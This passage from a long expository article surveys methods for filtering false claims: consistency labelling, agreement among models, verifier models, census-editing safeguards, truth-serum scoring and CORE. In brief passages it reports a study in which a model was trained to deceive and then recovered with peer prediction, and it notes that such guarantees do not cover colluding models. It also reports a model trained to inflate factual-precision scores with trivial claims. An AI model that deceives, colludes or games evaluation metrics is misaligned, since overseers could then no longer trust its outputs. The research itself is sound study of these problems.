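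More coherence doesn't always bring more accuracy either. Qiu and colleagues used a similar search to improve a small model's answers to mathematics problems. In their best setting, accuracy rose from 25 percent to an average peak of 46 percent, then fell to 36 percent by the end. The peak is exaggerated because it averages the best round of each run, so part of the decline may be chance. Some runs of early versions also collapsed, and the researchers suspect that the search had settled on coherent but poor answers.

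The Lind example assumes that the model's training data contained nothing about her. If the data included the fact that she writes in Finnish, the other labels might lead the model to judge truth, and it could then give the right answer from what it had learned. ICM's high accuracy on TruthfulQA is some evidence for this, since the true answers there often contradict a popular belief. That result is less convincing because of the possible leak, and because a classifier can pick out many of the true answers by their style. Shrivastava and colleagues warn that simple methods like theirs may fail where a human belief is consistent, salient and wrong. The model may have learned such a belief as a coherent error, and the labels could then agree on it.

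### What the experiments have tested

None of these studies took true claims that conflict with a pattern among their neighbours and counted how many ICM labelled false. Mahbub and colleagues came closest, by measuring how well ICM's labels matched the majority opinion in different groups:

| Group | Accuracy of ICM's labels |
|---|---|
| Germany | 88.7% |
| Nigeria | 76.9% |
| Pakistan | 72.5% |
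| US Republicans | 90.1% |
| US Independents | 76.5% |

They suggest that ICM does worse for groups that appear less often in the model's training text. That may explain part of the variation, but Britain was among the three countries with the worst results on new questions, even though English-language text surely contains a lot about Britain. In a different test with longer answers, the labels were 98 percent accurate for Independents and only 62.5 percent for Republicans. The labels also concern the majority opinions of whole groups, so the figures don't show what happens to a single unusual fact.

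Mahbub and colleagues took the four Nigeria questions where ICM's label was least predictable to the model, fixed their labels to the correct human answers, and ran the search again. Accuracy on new questions rose by more than 30 points, to 70 percent. When they chose the four questions at random instead, accuracy reached only 42 percent.

ICM can do very well when there should be no exceptions. In *Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models*, Alizadeh, Gilardi and Samei (2026) used it to label 8,094 statements that combine 38 human rights with 213 groups of people. They expected the same answer for every group, so a preference for uniform labels was an advantage. ICM's labels were wrong 4.1 percent of the time, compared with 12.0 percent for the same models without ICM and 9.9 percent for their chatbot versions. But some of the statements describe the world as it is. A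 model is marked wrong if it denies that people from North Korea have the right to leave their country, even though their government rarely lets them.

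## Does a second model add independent evidence?

A model that has learned a falsehood can repeat it in every answer it gives. Asking a different model may expose the mistake, but only if that model doesn't make it too.

### What agreement is worth

Suppose two models answer the same questions, each is wrong 20 percent of the time, and every question has ten equally likely wrong answers. If their errors are independent, both are wrong on 0.2 × 0.2 = 4 percent of the questions. They give the same wrong answer on a tenth of those, or 0.4 percent of all questions.

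Now suppose the two models share half of their errors, perhaps because they learned from the same websites. Both give the same wrong answer on 10 percent of the questions. On the remaining 90 percent, each model is wrong one time in nine, independently of the other. They give the same wrong answer by chance on another 0.1 percent of all the questions.

| | Independent errors | Half of errors shared |
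|---|---|---|
| Both right | 64.0% | 71.1% |
| Same wrong answer | 0.4% | 10.1% |
| Different answers | 35.6% | 18.8% |
| Accuracy when they agree | 99.4% | 87.6% |
| Likelihood ratio of agreement | 40 | 1.8 |

Before we ask the second model, the odds that the first model is right are 4 to 1. Agreement raises them to 160 to 1 if the models' errors are independent, but only to about 7 to 1 if half the errors are shared. Models that share errors also agree more often, which makes them look more reliable than they are.

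Agreement is also weaker evidence when there are fewer possible wrong answers. On yes-or-no questions, two wrong models always agree, so the accuracy of agreed answers falls from 99.4 to 94 percent even when the models' errors are independent.

### Rephrased questions and a verifier

*SAC3* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2023) was an early detector that used a second model. In one example, a model repeatedly answered that 3691 is not prime and gave factors such as 7 and 13, neither of which divides it.

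SAC3 has the model rephrase the question ten ways and answer each version. For example, "Is 3691 prime?" might become "Can 3691 be divided only by 1 and itself?" Another model, the *verifier*, answers the original question and the rephrasings. A language model then compares each new question and answer with the original pair, since "yes" to one wording can mean the same as "no" to another. The original answer is considered more suspicious when more of the new pairs conflict with the original pair.

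Zhang and colleagues tested this on 500 false answers about prime numbers and 500 about whether a US senator from a certain state had attended a certain college. GPT-3.5 was the model under test, and the verifier was a smaller model called Guanaco. The table shows the share of false answers caught:

| Check | Prime numbers | Senators |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 answers the same question again | 48% | 30% |
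| GPT-3.5 answers rephrased questions | 93% | 97% |
| Guanaco answers | 94% | 46% |
| Rephrasing and Guanaco combined | 99% | 86% |

Rephrasing accounted for most of the improvement. Adding Guanaco made the check worse on the senator questions, because Guanaco often declined to answer for lack of information. A model could also easily pass these tests for the wrong reason. Every number in the prime-number questions was prime, so a model that said yes to every rephrased question would have caught all the false answers without doing any arithmetic.

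The verifier outperformed rephrasing on the first of two sets of open-ended questions, with an AUROC of 0.88 compared with 0.81. On the second set it did worse than rephrasing, with 0.73 compared with 0.77. The verifier was better than GPT-3.5 at answering the first set.

In *Verify when Uncertain*, Xue, Greenewald and colleagues (2025) estimated the most that any detector could learn from a model's own repeated answers. They trained a neural network on labelled examples to make the best use of those answers. Existing methods were close to that limit. Adding a second model as a verifier raised the limit, sometimes even when the verifier was the weaker model.

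To save money, their own detector calls the verifier only when the first model's answers are moderately consistent. It accepts highly consistent answers without calling it, so it would probably accept the claim that 3691 isn't prime. Other recent detectors, such as CHORD, use a model's internal activity instead. SAC3 is now a baseline, for example in *Consistency Is the Key* (2025), which uses only SAC3's rephrasing part.

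### How often models make the same mistake

In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) studied multiple-choice answers from two public leaderboards. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60 percent of the time on one leaderboard, compared with 33 percent expected from random choices. On the other, which had more options per question, they did so 42 percent of the time, compared with 13 percent by chance.

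*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports even more overlap among 15 newer models. Those that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87 percent of the time on average. Some of the hardest questions were unfair because they depended on a document the models had not received, but these were a small part of the test.

Overlap also depends on the kind of error. *When LLMs Invent Rust Crates* (2026) examined code in which models referred to things that don't exist. Fifty-five percent of the invented module names came from more than one model, compared with 25 percent of the other inventions.

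Different models' forecasts look especially similar. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the errors of three leading models on 568 questions had an average correlation of 0.77, while the paper cites 0.1 to 0.3 as typical of human forecasters. Some of this correlation does not reflect a shared flaw, because every sensible forecaster errs in the same direction when something unlikely happens.

A formula from survey statistics converts such correlations into a number of independent votes. If n models have an average error correlation of r, then:

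effective number of votes = n / [1 + (n − 1) × r]

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested nine models from seven families on whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.39, which makes their nine votes equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9 percent of the time, compared with 99.99 percent for independent voters with the same individual accuracy. The study counted the answer chosen by most of 100 people as correct, and many of the questions divided people, so some of the shared errors may be reasonable readings.

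### Stronger models and models of one family

Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, asked models which of two responses was better and compared their choices with trusted labels. On 400 pairs, the results were:

| Panel | Average accuracy | Error correlation | Effective votes | Accuracy of majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five small open models | 66% | 0.20 | 2.8 | 70.5% |
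| Three Gemini models | 87% | 0.42 | 1.6 | 88.2% |
| GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | 92% | 0.56 | 1.4 | 93.3% |
| The six stronger models and the five small ones | 78% | 0.19 | 3.8 | 91.5% |

The strongest models made the fewest errors, but their errors overlapped the most. Any two of the GPT, Claude and Grok models were wrong together 7.7 times as often as independent models would have been. If each model is wrong 8 percent of the time, agreement between two raises the chance that the answer is right from 92 to about 95 percent. If their errors were independent, it would rise to 99 percent.

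Mistakes in the labels could explain part of this. Suppose 3 percent of the labels are wrong and two models make real errors independently on 5 percent of the pairs. Both models will usually be marked wrong where the label is wrong, which alone produces an error correlation of about 0.33. Hossain and colleagues found that adding random label errors hardly changed the correlation among small models, but small models make so many errors of their own that this result is weak evidence about strong models.

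Kim and colleagues also found that more accurate models shared more errors, even if they came from different companies. Models from the same company shared more errors than models from different companies, but only by 2 percentage points on one leaderboard and 7 on the other, after adjusting for accuracy and other features. Hossain and colleagues found almost no difference, with an average correlation of 0.42 between strong models from different companies and 0.40 among the Gemini models.

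*HalluScore* (2026) found that pairs of models from the same family (Qwen, DeepSeek or Claude) shared 62 to 70 percent of the questions on which they made up facts, though the made-up facts may have differed. In the Colombian test, however, Claude Opus answered more like Gemini than like Claude Sonnet. That comparison counted correct answers as well as mistakes, so accurate models would have looked alike even if their errors were unrelated. Choosing a verifier from another company may help a little, but it doesn't guarantee independence.

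### When a majority vote works

In the Colombian test, at least one of the 15 models was right on 98.4 percent of the questions, but the majority was right on only 84.3 percent. The best single model reached 90.5 percent. Someone without the correct answers wouldn't know which model to trust, so the vote could still be a sensible choice, even though it missed some questions that at least one model got right.

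*Consensus is Not Verification* (Denisov-Blanch, Kazdan and colleagues, 2026) tested several ways of combining up to 125 answers per question from five models. None consistently beat a single answer. The models were also better at predicting what other models would say than at judging what was true. When the researchers showed models strings of random characters and told them to choose A, B, C or D, some pairs still agreed more often than chance, even though no answer was correct. Part of their agreement must therefore come from shared habits, such as a preference for certain letters.

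Denisov-Blanch and colleagues describe yes-or-no questions, which they used in their main tests, as the most favorable setting for voting. In one respect they are the least favorable, because wrong answers have nowhere to scatter. Liu (2026), in *LLMs as a Jury*, got better results with mathematics problems that have many possible wrong answers. One model wrote 12 solutions to each problem, and a panel of four models from different families solved it separately. The table compares two ways of choosing among the 12 solutions, with the last column showing how often the whole panel gave the same wrong answer:

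| Test | Most common of the 12 answers | Panel's choice | Best possible choice | Whole panel agrees on a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024, mathematics | 36.7% | 56.7% | 56.7% | 0% |
| OlympiadBench, mathematics | 65.4% | 72.6% | 79.1% | 4.0% |
| GPQA, science | 33.3% | 35.9% | 53.0% | 3.0% |
| MMLU-Pro, general knowledge | 43.8% | 46.2% | 48.9% | 14.3% |

The AIME result comes from only 30 problems, but the panel also did clearly better on OlympiadBench's 674 problems. The gain on GPQA was too small to rule out chance.

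Liu separates failing on the same questions from giving the same wrong answer. If s is the probability that a wrong model picks the most tempting wrong answer, then for M models:

P(all give the same wrong answer) = P(all are wrong) × s^M

Four independent models that are each right 80 percent of the time would all be wrong on 0.16 percent of the questions. With an error correlation of 0.4, this rises to 5 percent in Liu's model. All four give the same wrong answer only 0.3 percent of the time if s is 0.5, but 3.3 percent of the time if s is 0.9. Models that tend to get the same questions wrong can therefore still be used to check one another if their wrong answers differ.

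Different models usually invent different references. In *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters*, Naser (2026) had ten models list academic papers and searched for them in three databases. Of the titles that only one model named, 16.5 percent matched a real paper, compared with 87.4 percent of those that two models named and 95.6 percent of those that three or more named.

A filter that required agreement would still discard every real paper that only one model named. The 16.5 percent figure probably undercounts these papers, because the matching was strict. In a sample of 75 near matches, 71 were real papers. The models also favored famous work. The real papers they named typically had hundreds of citations, compared with 50 to 100 for a typical paper in these fields. Requiring agreement would probably strengthen this preference, though Naser didn't measure this.

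### Do model judges reward predictability?

A second model can also judge a claim directly instead of answering the question. If judges favor predictable text, their verdicts will partly repeat the reconstruction score. Earlier research found that model judges scored predictable text higher than people did.

Nik Khah and Bahreini tested whether this preference grows when developers train a text predictor to be an assistant. They followed two families of 7-billion-parameter models through that training, and used a model from each family to measure how predictable the other family's stories were. The stories became 7 to 9 percent more predictable in one family and about 24 percent more predictable in the other.

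The models' judgments hardly changed. Each model judged which story was better in 200 pairs written by the other family, and the analysis adjusted for length. No trained model's preference for the more predictable story grew by even one percentage point. The study used only ten writing prompts, so it couldn't rule out growth of up to 2.7 points on an average pair, or about 5 points on the pairs that differed most in predictability.

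The wording of the question mattered much more. When asked which story was more creative, one trained model chose a word-shuffled version over the original 87 percent of the time.

These results suggest that not every model judge rewards predictability, but they concern preferences in fiction. A judge of factual claims could show no preference for predictable prose and still reject an unusual fact because it conflicts with what the model has learned.

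### Recalling a fact or looking it up

Suppose a second model has never read anything about Marta Lind, the invented novelist. It will favor "Swedish" whichever language she writes in, because Stockholm novelists usually write in Swedish, so its answer has a likelihood ratio of 1. If a filter has already accounted for that base rate, treating the answer as new evidence would count the base rate twice. Ten such models would add no more evidence than one.

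A model that consults a library catalogue gets new information, because the catalogue's entry for Lind depends on the language of her books. Suppose one Stockholm novelist in 50 writes in Finnish, and the catalogue lists Finnish for 95 percent of them and, by mistake, for 0.1 percent of the others. If it lists Finnish for Lind, the probability that she writes in Finnish rises from 2 to 95 percent. A calculation can also provide new evidence. To confirm that 3691 is prime, a program only has to try dividing it by each prime up to 59.

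Denisov-Blanch and colleagues expect looking claims up to work better than voting among models, because it adds information the models lack, but they didn't test this. *Truthfulness Does Not Scale Like Reasoning* suggests using agreement among models only as a warning sign that a question may need to be looked up. None of the studies above gave a second model the same obscure claims with and without access to a source, so they can't show how many obscure but true claims a search would keep from being filtered out.

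The source also has to be independent of the original mistake, as first names were in the census. If a second model searches the web and finds the article from which the first model learned a falsehood, its agreement adds no evidence.

A failed search is weaker evidence than a successful one, especially for obscure subjects. Naser had a model with web access check 75 references that the databases had failed to match, and it found that eight were real.

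## Which safeguards from survey editing carry over to claim filters?

An agency that doubts the imaginary bakery's June sales can telephone the bakery, and survey agencies rely heavily on such calls. *Probability-Sampling Approach to Editing* (Ilves and Laitila, 2009) cites a Canadian retail survey in which recontacting only a third of the suspicious businesses barely reduced the quality of the estimates. A claim filter often has no source it can usefully ask. A language model may repeat its mistake when asked again, and the author of an old web page may be impossible to reach.

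Agencies also publish mostly totals and averages. If one bakery reports 500 euros too much and another 500 too little, the total is still right. False claims don't cancel out, because people use them one at a time. The ONS explains in its account of the 2021 census in England and Wales that imputation aims to preserve the distribution of answers, not to find the correct value for each person. A collection of claims could have the right share of novelists who write in Finnish and still be wrong about which ones do.

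A statistical agency may have a register of every bakery in the country, so it knows how many bakeries each survey respondent represents. A filter for claims from the web or a language model usually has no such list. Its operators don't know what share of the claims is false, and without that base rate they can't turn a score into a probability of error.

### Keeping rare answers without copying them

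When a census office fills gaps with answers copied from other respondents, it can multiply a rare answer, including a mistaken one. Scotland's Census' *Edit and Imputation Final Methodology* describes how the 2022 census dealt with this. A *hard edit* covers combinations that are impossible, or so rare that most cases are errors, such as a person under 17 driving to work. The census office removes these. A *soft edit* covers combinations that are unlikely but possible, such as a man more than 65 years older than his child. The office keeps these but avoids adding disproportionately many through imputation. Scotland's Census' *Edit and imputation* gives another example of a soft edit, a retired person under 45.

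People have to decide which edit rules are hard, and their decisions can differ. Scotland's rules remove cases of a 15-year-old husband or wife, while the ONS allows such cases in England and Wales and only monitors their number. National Records of Scotland's archived page *Edit and Imputation* acknowledges that some cases removed by hard edits may be genuine. Soft edits are also harder to automate. *Automatic editing with hard and soft edits* (Scholtus, 2013) says that automatic and human editing give different results partly because automatic methods cannot handle soft edits, and it presents an algorithm that can distinguish hard edits from soft ones.

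A claim filter could likewise keep an improbable claim but mark it, so that developers don't use it as an example when a model writes more training data, or have a model paraphrase it fifty times. In a method like ICM, where every label becomes evidence about the others, a marked claim could keep its own label without affecting the labels of other claims. The Scottish office also records whether each value was given by the respondent or imputed by the office. A similar record would let users of a filtered collection undo the filter's changes. Users of the 2000 US census could not undo the changes made to records of same-sex spouses.

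Soft edits still make rare answers slightly rarer. Suppose that 1 percent of 10,000 people have an unusual answer and that a random tenth of the answers are missing. The census office receives 90 of the 100 unusual answers. If it bars those 90 records as donors, it fills all 1,000 gaps with common answers and publishes a share of 0.9 percent, whereas a hard edit would reduce the share to zero.

The larger problem is that errors stay in the data. In the 2021 census, the ONS found far more people recorded as opposite-sex civil partners than had legally registered. Many were recorded as having dissolved such a partnership, although no couple had yet done so. The ONS responded with a soft edit that prevented these records from being used as donors for imputation. This stopped the mistakes from spreading but did not correct them. The ONS could tell that most of these rare answers were wrong by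 comparing them with the legal register, and a claim filter will seldom have such a complete source to check against.

### Reviewing what the filter flags

Sending flagged claims to review instead of deleting them can save true ones. The filter in the earlier example of 1,000 claims discarded 251, of which 105 were true. Suppose that reviewers with access to outside sources judge 90 percent of these 251 correctly. They would restore about 95 true claims and let in about 15 false ones. The share of true claims kept would rise from 87 to 99 percent, while the accuracy of the collection would fall only from 93 to 92 percent.

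The reviewers need those sources. A reviewer who sees that Marta Lind is a Stockholm novelist, and rejects the claim that she writes in Finnish because Stockholm novelists write in Swedish, is repeating the filter's reasoning. Kennickell's *Dirty and Unknown* describes similar risks at the US Federal Reserve, whose experts reviewed all 6,492 interviews in a 2010 survey of household finances. Kennickell calls the work difficult and tedious. People tend to see patterns even in random data, so reviewers sometimes change correct answers. Kennickell compared edited and unedited versions of the survey and concluded that the Federal Reserve could review more selectively.

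In the example, reviewers check between two and three claims for every true one they restore. If only 5 percent of the flagged claims were true, they would have to check more than 20 for each one restored. A filter could reduce reviewers' work by ranking claims by how much harm an error would do, much as the ONS score ranks records by their effect on a total.

Kennickell also warns that editing causes bias if it can detect only one kind of error, such as values that are too large. A reconstruction score has this weakness because it flags only improbable claims. Even careful review of the flagged claims will miss the plausible falsehoods that passed.

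### Checking a random sample of the rest

To find errors that selective editing misses, Ilves and Laitila add a second step. The agency first checks the responses with the highest scores, then draws a random sample from the others and checks those too. It uses the errors in the sample to estimate the total error among all the unchecked responses:

corrected total = total after the first step − sum of (error found × number of units it represents)

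If the agency samples one in ten of the remaining responses, each error it finds gets a weight of ten, in addition to the respondent's usual survey weight.

Ilves and Laitila tested this on an artificial population of 10,000 in which 40 percent of the answers came from the wrong distribution. They compared the combined procedure with selective editing alone, at about the same number of checks (11 to 14 percent of the responses). The table shows the results when the score depended directly on the reported value, with the typical error as a share of the true total:

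| Direction of the errors | Bias, selective editing | Typical error, selective editing | Bias, combined | Typical error, combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both ways | 2% | 3% | 0% | 6% |
| Mostly too low | 18% | 18% | 0% | 5% |
| Mostly too high | 24% | 24% | 0% | 8% |

The random sample removes the bias in all three cases. It makes the estimate less precise when errors go both ways, because selective editing then leaves little bias to correct and the sample adds chance variation. When the score was only weakly related to the reported value, selective editing had a bias of up to 32 percent. When the score was weak and errors went both ways, checking only a random sample gave a smaller typical error than selective editing.

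Errors that get past a claim filter lean towards what is typical, so the two lopsided cases are probably the better guide, although Ilves and Laitila studied numbers, not claims. Suppose a filter passes 10,000 claims, and people check a random 400 of them against outside sources and find 28 false. The estimated error rate is 7 percent, with a 95 percent confidence interval of about 4.5 to 9.5 percent, so the collection probably contains between 450 and 950 false claims. An agency could subtract the estimated error from its total and publish the result, but the filter's owner knows only roughly how many claims are false and, apart from those 28, not which ones.

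If a filter deletes claims, people also need to check a random sample of the deleted ones, since the passed claims can't be used to estimate how many true claims the filter removed. They would have to draw extra claims about rare cases for both the passed and deleted samples. If 2 percent of the passed claims concern obscure subjects, a simple random sample of 400 would contain only about eight of them.

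Kennickell recommends random checks for another reason: rules can go out of date, and new kinds of error can appear. Random checks would also reveal errors that a filter has learned to pass, a risk noted earlier for Spain's health survey system.

### Allowing for difficulty

Zhou, Mueller and colleagues (2023), in *Detecting Errors in a Numerical Response via any Regression Model*, distinguish two reasons why a correct value can be far from its prediction. The model may have seen too few similar cases, or the true values may vary widely even among similar cases. Their *veracity score* divides the gap by estimates of both:

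veracity score = |reported value − predicted value| / (uncertainty of the prediction + usual size of the gap)

The method estimates the uncertainty of the prediction by training the model many times on random resamples of the data and measuring how much its predictions vary. A separate model estimates the usual size of the gap for similar cases. Despite the name, a high veracity score means a value is suspicious.

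Suppose that the bakery and a wedding caterer both report sales 60,000 euros above their predictions, so the plain gap is the same for both. For the bakery, the two uncertainties are 2,000 and 4,000 euros, and the score is 10. For the caterer, whose sales are much less regular, they are 20,000 and 40,000 euros, and the score is 1. On an artificial dataset in which some regions were much harder to predict than others, the veracity score found 19 of 27 errors and the plain gap found 6.

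The drawback of the correction is that a real error of 60,000 euros at the caterer would also score only 1. Zhou and colleagues prove that their score separates an error from a correct value at least as well as the plain gap does, provided the correct value is at least as hard to predict as the wrong one. By the same reasoning, their score does no better than the plain gap, and can do worse, when the wrong value is harder to predict. Language models make many of their errors about obscure subjects, so this could matter a lot for claims.

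For words, we can replace the gap with the claim's surprise, the negative logarithm of its probability, and divide by the surprise that the model expects on average across all possible answers. The table applies this to Lind. It assumes that the model gives Swedish a probability of 0.90, English 0.06, and Finnish and three other languages 0.01 each:

| Claim about Lind | True? | Surprise | Expected surprise | Corrected score |
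|---|---|---|---|---|
| Born on 14 May | yes | 5.90 | 5.90 | 1 |
| Born on any other date | no | 5.90 | 5.90 | 1 |
| Writes in Swedish | no | 0.11 | 0.45 | 0.2 |
| Writes in Finnish | yes | 4.61 | 0.45 | 10 |

Without the correction, a filter that rejects every claim with a surprise above 5 would discard every possible birthday. With it, a filter that rejects scores above 3 passes the true birthday and the 364 wrong dates. The correction stops the filter from rejecting a claim for being unpredictable, but it adds no evidence that the claim is true.

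The true claim about her language now stands out even more. The model assigns a high probability to her writing in Swedish, so the expected surprise is low, and dividing by that small number makes the score large. A correction based on the model's uncertainty can't protect a rare truth when the model underestimates that uncertainty.

Zhou and colleagues take another precaution that would be easy to copy in a claim filter. Because errors in the data also distort the uncertainty estimates, they remove the most suspicious records and retrain the model. To decide how many to remove, they test how well each new model predicts the whole dataset, including the removed records. If they tested it only on the remaining records, removing more would always seem to help.

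### Rewarding answers that are more common than expected

In 2004 Dražen Prelec proposed a way of scoring survey answers that can favor a correct minority. In the *Bayesian Truth Serum*, each person gives an answer and also predicts how many others will give each answer. The main part of the score is:

information score = log (share of people who gave the answer / share that people predicted)

The second part of the score rewards accurate predictions. The predicted share is the geometric mean of the n individual predictions, which is the nth root of their product.

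Suppose we ask 100 readers which language Lind writes in. Thirty have seen her books and say Finnish, and the other 70 guess Swedish. If everyone predicts that 10 percent will say Finnish and 90 percent Swedish, "Finnish" scores log(0.30/0.10) = 1.10 and "Swedish" scores log(0.70/0.90) = −0.25. A majority vote would choose Swedish. An answer doesn't score well just because it is rare, since "Finnish" would get −0.69 if only five people had said it. The method also works only if some readers know the answer. If all 100 guessed Swedish, "Swedish" would get a positive score because it would be more common than predicted.

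Goel adapted the idea to a single model in *On The Truthfulness of ‘Surprisingly Likely’ Responses of Large Language Models*. "Amsterdam" is a likely answer to almost any question about a Dutch city, while "The Hague" becomes much more likely when the question asks which Dutch city is the seat of government. Goel therefore divided an answer's probability given the question by its probability after a bare question mark, and chose the answer with the highest ratio. On TruthfulQA, this raised the accuracy of Llama-2 with 7 billion parameters from 34 to 58 percent.

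Much of that gain may have another cause. Averaging the log-probability over an answer's tokens was enough to raise the same model to 54 percent. That adjustment did not help the largest GPT-2 model, which rose from 36 to 52 percent with the ratio. Goel also reports that accuracy could reach 66 percent with a rule that gave much more weight to how improbable an answer was without the question. That rule nearly ignores the question, so it can hardly be measuring truth, and its accuracy probably comes from the style and length of TruthfulQA's correct answers.

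The ratio lowered accuracy on some kinds of question. For the same Llama model, accuracy fell from 86 to 29 percent on logical falsehoods, which include whether all real numbers are real numbers. In the misinformation category, where the right answer is often "I have no comment", it fell from 75 to 8 percent. On two tests of common sense, the ratio mostly helped or made little difference.

### Training models with their peers' answers

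Mytsyk, Zhang and Krishnamurthy (2026), in *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning*, used Prelec's score to train models not to give in to a user's opinion. A model answered each true-or-false question 64 times and predicted what percentage of people would answer "true". The training rewarded the highest-scoring responses and did not use an answer key. After training, SmolLM3-3B changed 4 percent of its answers when a user stated an opinion, down from 23 percent, and its accuracy under this pressure rose from 80 to 93 percent.

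Without the prediction part of the score, the model gave the same answer to every question. Three of the five models did not improve significantly on the true-or-false questions, and training took about 80 times as much computation as two methods that used correct answers. More importantly for a fact filter, Mytsyk and colleagues point out that the score concerns what a model believes, not what is correct. It can stop a model from hiding what it has learned about Lind, but it can't help a model that has learned nothing about her or something false.

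A related method, *peer prediction*, rewards an answer for helping to predict other answers. In Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, a small model called the expert estimates the probability of one model's answer before and after it sees another's:

score of answer A = log P(answer B | answer A) − log P(answer B)

Researchers trained an 8-billion-parameter model to deceive, then retrained it to prefer answers that scored well under peer prediction. This recovered most of the lost accuracy, even though the expert model used in the scoring had only 135 million parameters. Models asked to judge answers directly did worse than chance against deceptive models 5 to 20 times their size. Peer prediction still worked when the size gap exceeded a hundredfold, though it took roughly two to three times as much computation.

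The reward can still penalize a lone correct answer. Suppose the expert assigns a probability of 0.90 to another model saying "Swedish", then lowers it to 0.60 after seeing the correct answer, "Finnish". If the other model does say "Swedish", the correct answer scores log(0.60/0.90) = −0.41. A fuller answer might score better. Qiu and colleagues argue that someone who solves a tricky problem can often foresee others' mistakes, so an explanation that most people wrongly assume Swedish could help the expert predict the other model's answer. Their guarantees assume either that the models have similar background beliefs or that there are many varied models. The guarantees do not cover collusion, and models with the same misconception can support one another's answers even without colluding.

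*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* concludes that no rule for combining models' answers can recover correct answers that only a minority of the models give, unless it has outside information. That is too strong as a general claim, because Prelec's method can in principle do this without outside information. But the paper's result for majority voting shows why a filter shouldn't simply reward agreement.

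### Giving no credit for trivial truths

A filter that removes every unusual claim can make a collection look more accurate because the remaining claims carry little information. Researchers often measure the *factual precision* of a text, the share of its claims that a source supports. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) show in *CORE* that this measure is easy to inflate. They trained a language model to write biographies full of obvious statements, and its precision rose from 54 to 83 percent. Training it to repeat itself instead raised precision to 78 percent.

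Their remedy, CORE, selects which claims to count before anyone checks them. If one claim follows from another, it counts only one of the two. To choose between them, it gives each claim a weight:

weight = −log P(claim | facts true of nearly everyone in this kind of text)

CORE selects the set of claims with the greatest total weight, leaving out any that follow from obvious facts, such as, in a biography, that the person exists and breathes. Suppose a biography of Lind says in eight different ways that she is a writer and also makes two false claims. Its factual precision is 80 percent. CORE counts the eight statements as one, so the precision falls to 33 percent.

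With CORE, the ordinary biographies scored 50 percent, the trivial ones 36 percent and the repetitive ones 22 percent. In another test, Jiang and colleagues falsified some claims in the ordinary biographies, which lowered their precision from 54 to 48 percent. Adding ten trivial sentences to each altered biography raised precision to 57 percent, above the original figure. With CORE, the altered biographies scored 41 to 42 percent with or without the extra sentences.

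CORE weights each claim by how surprising it is, the same measure a reconstruction filter uses to reject claims. Giving surprising claims more weight is safe in CORE because a claim counts in a text's favor only if an outside source supports it. An improbable falsehood also gets a high weight, but it counts against the text. CORE can therefore evaluate a filter but not replace one, since somebody still has to check the claims. It also uses language models to determine which claims follow from others, and they sometimes get this wrong.

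### A test that counts lost truths

The test suggested earlier for detectors would also suit filters and their safeguards. It could work like this:

1. Take true claims from an outside source, such as a library catalogue, that played no part in building the filter.
2. Sort them by rarity before the filter scores them.
3. Pair each with a false claim about the same subject. If the truth is unusual, use the usual answer as the false one. Add a separate set of real mistakes by language models.
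4. Choose a threshold on other claims, then apply it to all of these.
5. Report the share of true and false claims kept in each group, with and without each safeguard.

The second step needs separate measures for obscure subjects and unusual facts. For subjects, Jiang and colleagues take the higher of a person's Wikipedia page views and the number of times the person appears in a large collection of text, then sort people into four bands: below 100, 100 to 999, 1,000 to 4,999, and 5,000 or more. For facts, researchers could use the share of similar cases in which the fact holds, such as the share of Stockholm novelists in the catalogue who write in Finnish. Both measures have to come from counts, not from the second model's probabilities. Otherwise the test would define a rare truth as one to which the filter assigns a low probability, and the result would follow from the definition.

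With two levels of each kind of rarity, a filter's results might look like this (the figures are invented):

| Subject | Fact | True claims kept | False claims kept | Likelihood ratio for passing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Famous | usual | 97% | 10% | 9.7 |
| Famous | unusual | 85% | 40% | 2.1 |
| Obscure | usual | 90% | 45% | 2.0 |
| Obscure | unusual | 20% | 80% | 0.25 |

This filter works on three of the groups. In the fourth, a false claim is four times as likely to pass as a true one, so the filter should send those claims to be checked against a source. Recomputing the table after a correction for difficulty would show whether the correction lets more true claims in that group pass or only more false ones. Scoring every claim with and without a relevant document in the context would show how much a lookup helps with obscure truths, a question the studies of second models left open.

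The outside source will also contain errors, concentrated among the rare cases as they were in the census. Suppose that 100 of 10,000 catalogue entries are genuinely unusual and that cataloguers have wrongly given half a percent of the others an unusual value. The catalogue then shows about 150 unusual entries, a third of them false, and the test would count the filter's correct rejections of those false entries as mistakes. Each unusual entry therefore needs confirmation from a second source, such as the book itself.

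For the precision suggested earlier, the test needs about 400 true and 400 false claims in each of the four groups, or 3,200 in all. The true claims in the last group will be the hardest to find. If one obscure novelist in 50 writes in an unexpected language, researchers would have to search about 20,000 catalogue entries to find 400.
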